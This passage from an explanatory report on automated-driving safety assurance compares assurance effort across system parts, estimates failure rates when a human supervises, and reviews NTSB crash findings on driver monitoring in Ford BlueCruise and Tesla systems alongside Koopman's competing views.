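| Controller | High | Low | High | Low | Stability margins, worst-case running time and tests on slippery roads |
| Brakes, steering and power | High | Low | High | Low | Hardware failure analysis, and tests that disable one channel or supply at a time |

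The parts need different kinds of assurance work, so adding up their ratings would be a mistake. The brakes need thorough evidence before release and again when the hardware changes. Perception needs tests that engineers can repeat on fresh data after every retraining, so it takes the most effort over the life of the car. The planner needs the next most, particularly for behaviour that the checker does not test, such as waiting for a school bus. Tracking code takes little effort to review, and the Tempe crash showed that it is worth reviewing early.

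For perception, engineers should count the mistakes that create a hazard. *The missing link* (2021) proposes measures that include only these. Suppose an old detector misses 20 pedestrians in a test, including 2 in the car's path, and a new one misses 15, including 5 in the path. The new detector has a lower miss rate by the usual measure, but it is more dangerous.

Standards sometimes require assurance effort where the system's design already provides protection. ASIL decomposition would allow a lower ASIL for each of the three sensor channels only if each could meet the whole requirement by itself. None can, so Werling and colleagues keep the original ASIL for all three, even though voting among the channels already protects the car from a bug in any one of them.

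### When a human supervises

Engineers of driver-assistance systems can leave some mistakes to the driver if the driver can correct them. Werling and colleagues use lane keeping as an example. A driver can't counteract extreme steering even with both hands on the wheel, so the car needs a steering limiter developed to ASIL D. The limiter is simple and doesn't need to detect the lane. The driver can probably correct a gentle drift, so the company might accept one every 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a drift would support the claim that the system meets that rate.

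The argument then depends on how often drivers correct the system. Suppose an assistance system fails to detect the pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 conflicts, a hundred times as often as the driverless car. At two conflicts an hour, it fails 2 × 10⁻³ times an hour. If the driver fails to correct 1 in 100 of those failures, the rate of uncorrected failures is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same as the driverless car's failure rate. If the driver fails to correct 28%, the rate is 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 28 times as high.

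The 28% comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), which studied people supervising a highly reliable but imperfect system on a test track. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into a car or a bag while looking at it, despite reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. With so few drivers, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 39%, and one surprise on a test track differs from driving in town. But the result shows that attention involves more than where drivers look, and *Automation Expectation Mismatch* concludes that they also have to understand that they need to act.

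Longer studies show that drivers adapt to the monitoring. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who were new to such systems drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial attention reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to stop a warning before it escalated, and they looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings. In a companion study of a Volvo system, one group was distracted more than 30% of the time.

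Driver adaptation may depend on the system and the road. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* found that drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change over five drives. These samples are all small, so a company needs data on its own system from many more drivers.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how a driver-monitoring rule can fail. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free assistance system, hit a stationary car at 120 km/h in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. In the five seconds before impact, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset a timer that triggered a warning only after five seconds of looking away.

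In the last 30 seconds, he looked away from the road for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, expects a system to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and to reset its count only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A monitor with this rule should have detected his distraction. But he had already received two warnings in those 30 seconds, so another might not have been enough.

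Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise crashed in Philadelphia and killed two people. Its driver was impaired, probably using a phone, and driving at about 72 mph (116 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) work zone. NTSB investigators found that when someone looked at a phone held on top of the steering wheel, the driver monitor classified them as looking through the windscreen. They also criticised Ford for allowing such a high speed, which a limit written into the software could have prevented. Neither car braked before its crash, and the NTSB thinks the emergency braking in those cars probably could not have handled either situation.

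The same criteria give a different ranking for driver assistance.

| Part | Authority | Uncertainty | Dependence | Change | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and driver monitoring | High | High | High | Medium | Months of ordinary driving, plus staged surprises that give no warning |
| Handover | High | High | High | Medium | The time drivers take to regain control, including when they don't expect to |
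| Limits on steering and braking | High | Low | High | Low | Tests at each limit, and trials of whether ordinary drivers can correct the car there |
| Learned perception and planner | Medium | High | Medium | High | The rate of dangerous mistakes, and how long each leaves the driver to react |
| Brakes, steering and power | High | Low | High | Low | Hardware failure analysis, and tests that the driver can still brake and steer |

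Small design choices affect handover. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people used to a system that switches off when they steer are less willing to put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. The timing of warnings also matters. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, seven systems failed to give an inattentive driver two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. A safety case also has to cover drivers who intervene when they shouldn't. Investigators have confirmed that a driver overrode Full Self-Driving in a fatal Tesla crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

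A driver who is legally responsible for a crash may not have been able to prevent it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people hold drivers responsible even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. A safety case therefore needs measurements of what drivers can do, which require good records that manufacturers don't always have. Ford learned of one of two BlueCruise crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crash reports that manufacturers have sent to NHTSA, partly because its cars transmit crash data automatically. Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the federal records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily fill the gaps.

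All this effort may add little safety. IIHS found that partial automation in older BMW and Nissan cars had no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. If newer systems are similar, a company that wants to prevent crashes would do better to improve its emergency braking than its lane centring.

### Competing advice

In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Koopman treats safety as satisfying many constraints instead of minimising total risk. Under this approach, a company can't offset a danger to construction workers by protecting other pedestrians better, even if total injuries fall. Car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but he argues in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) that acceptable safety requires more than that.

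According to James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, Koopman considers it a mistake to think that testing produces safety. He wants everyone who builds these systems to know the basics of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human–computer interaction. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he says he finds response time most troublesome in systems that combine a person with a machine.

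Koopman's approach would gain support if serious failures kept occurring in particular situations, or affecting particular groups of people, while the overall crash rate fell. Waymo's school-bus violations are one such case. The approach would matter less if cars with low overall crash rates also had few failures of this kind.

Makers of structured stacks recommend focusing assurance effort on the boundaries between parts. GM's Agarwal argues that readable outputs let engineers test components separately and find the cause of a failure more easily, which shortens each round of improvement. GM has a commercial interest in this argument, but BMW's hundredfold reduction in test data shows how much structure can help if the parts fail independently.

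Engineers can test that condition by counting how often at least two channels miss the same pedestrian. If BMW's illustrative estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is right, this should happen about 11 times in a million new encounters. A count near 11 would favour putting effort into separate channels and component tests. If the count were 100, the channels would share many of their failures, and most of the saving would disappear.

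The makers of single-network stacks would probably spend the money differently, though this has to be inferred from their arguments about design. If Tesla's Elluswamy is right that information is lost between separate parts, a company should spend less on testing those parts and more on varied training data, closed-loop simulation and fleet monitoring. This would also avoid the risk of improving a detector's score without improving the driving.

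The best evidence for this approach would be a long driverless record in which serious failures become rarer with each retraining and old ones do not return. That evidence would be stronger if adding an independent checker prevented few further crashes. Tesla's Cybercab could provide part of the record. It has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla began using a small number commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Outsiders could judge the record only if Tesla published the crashes and the distance driven by each software version.
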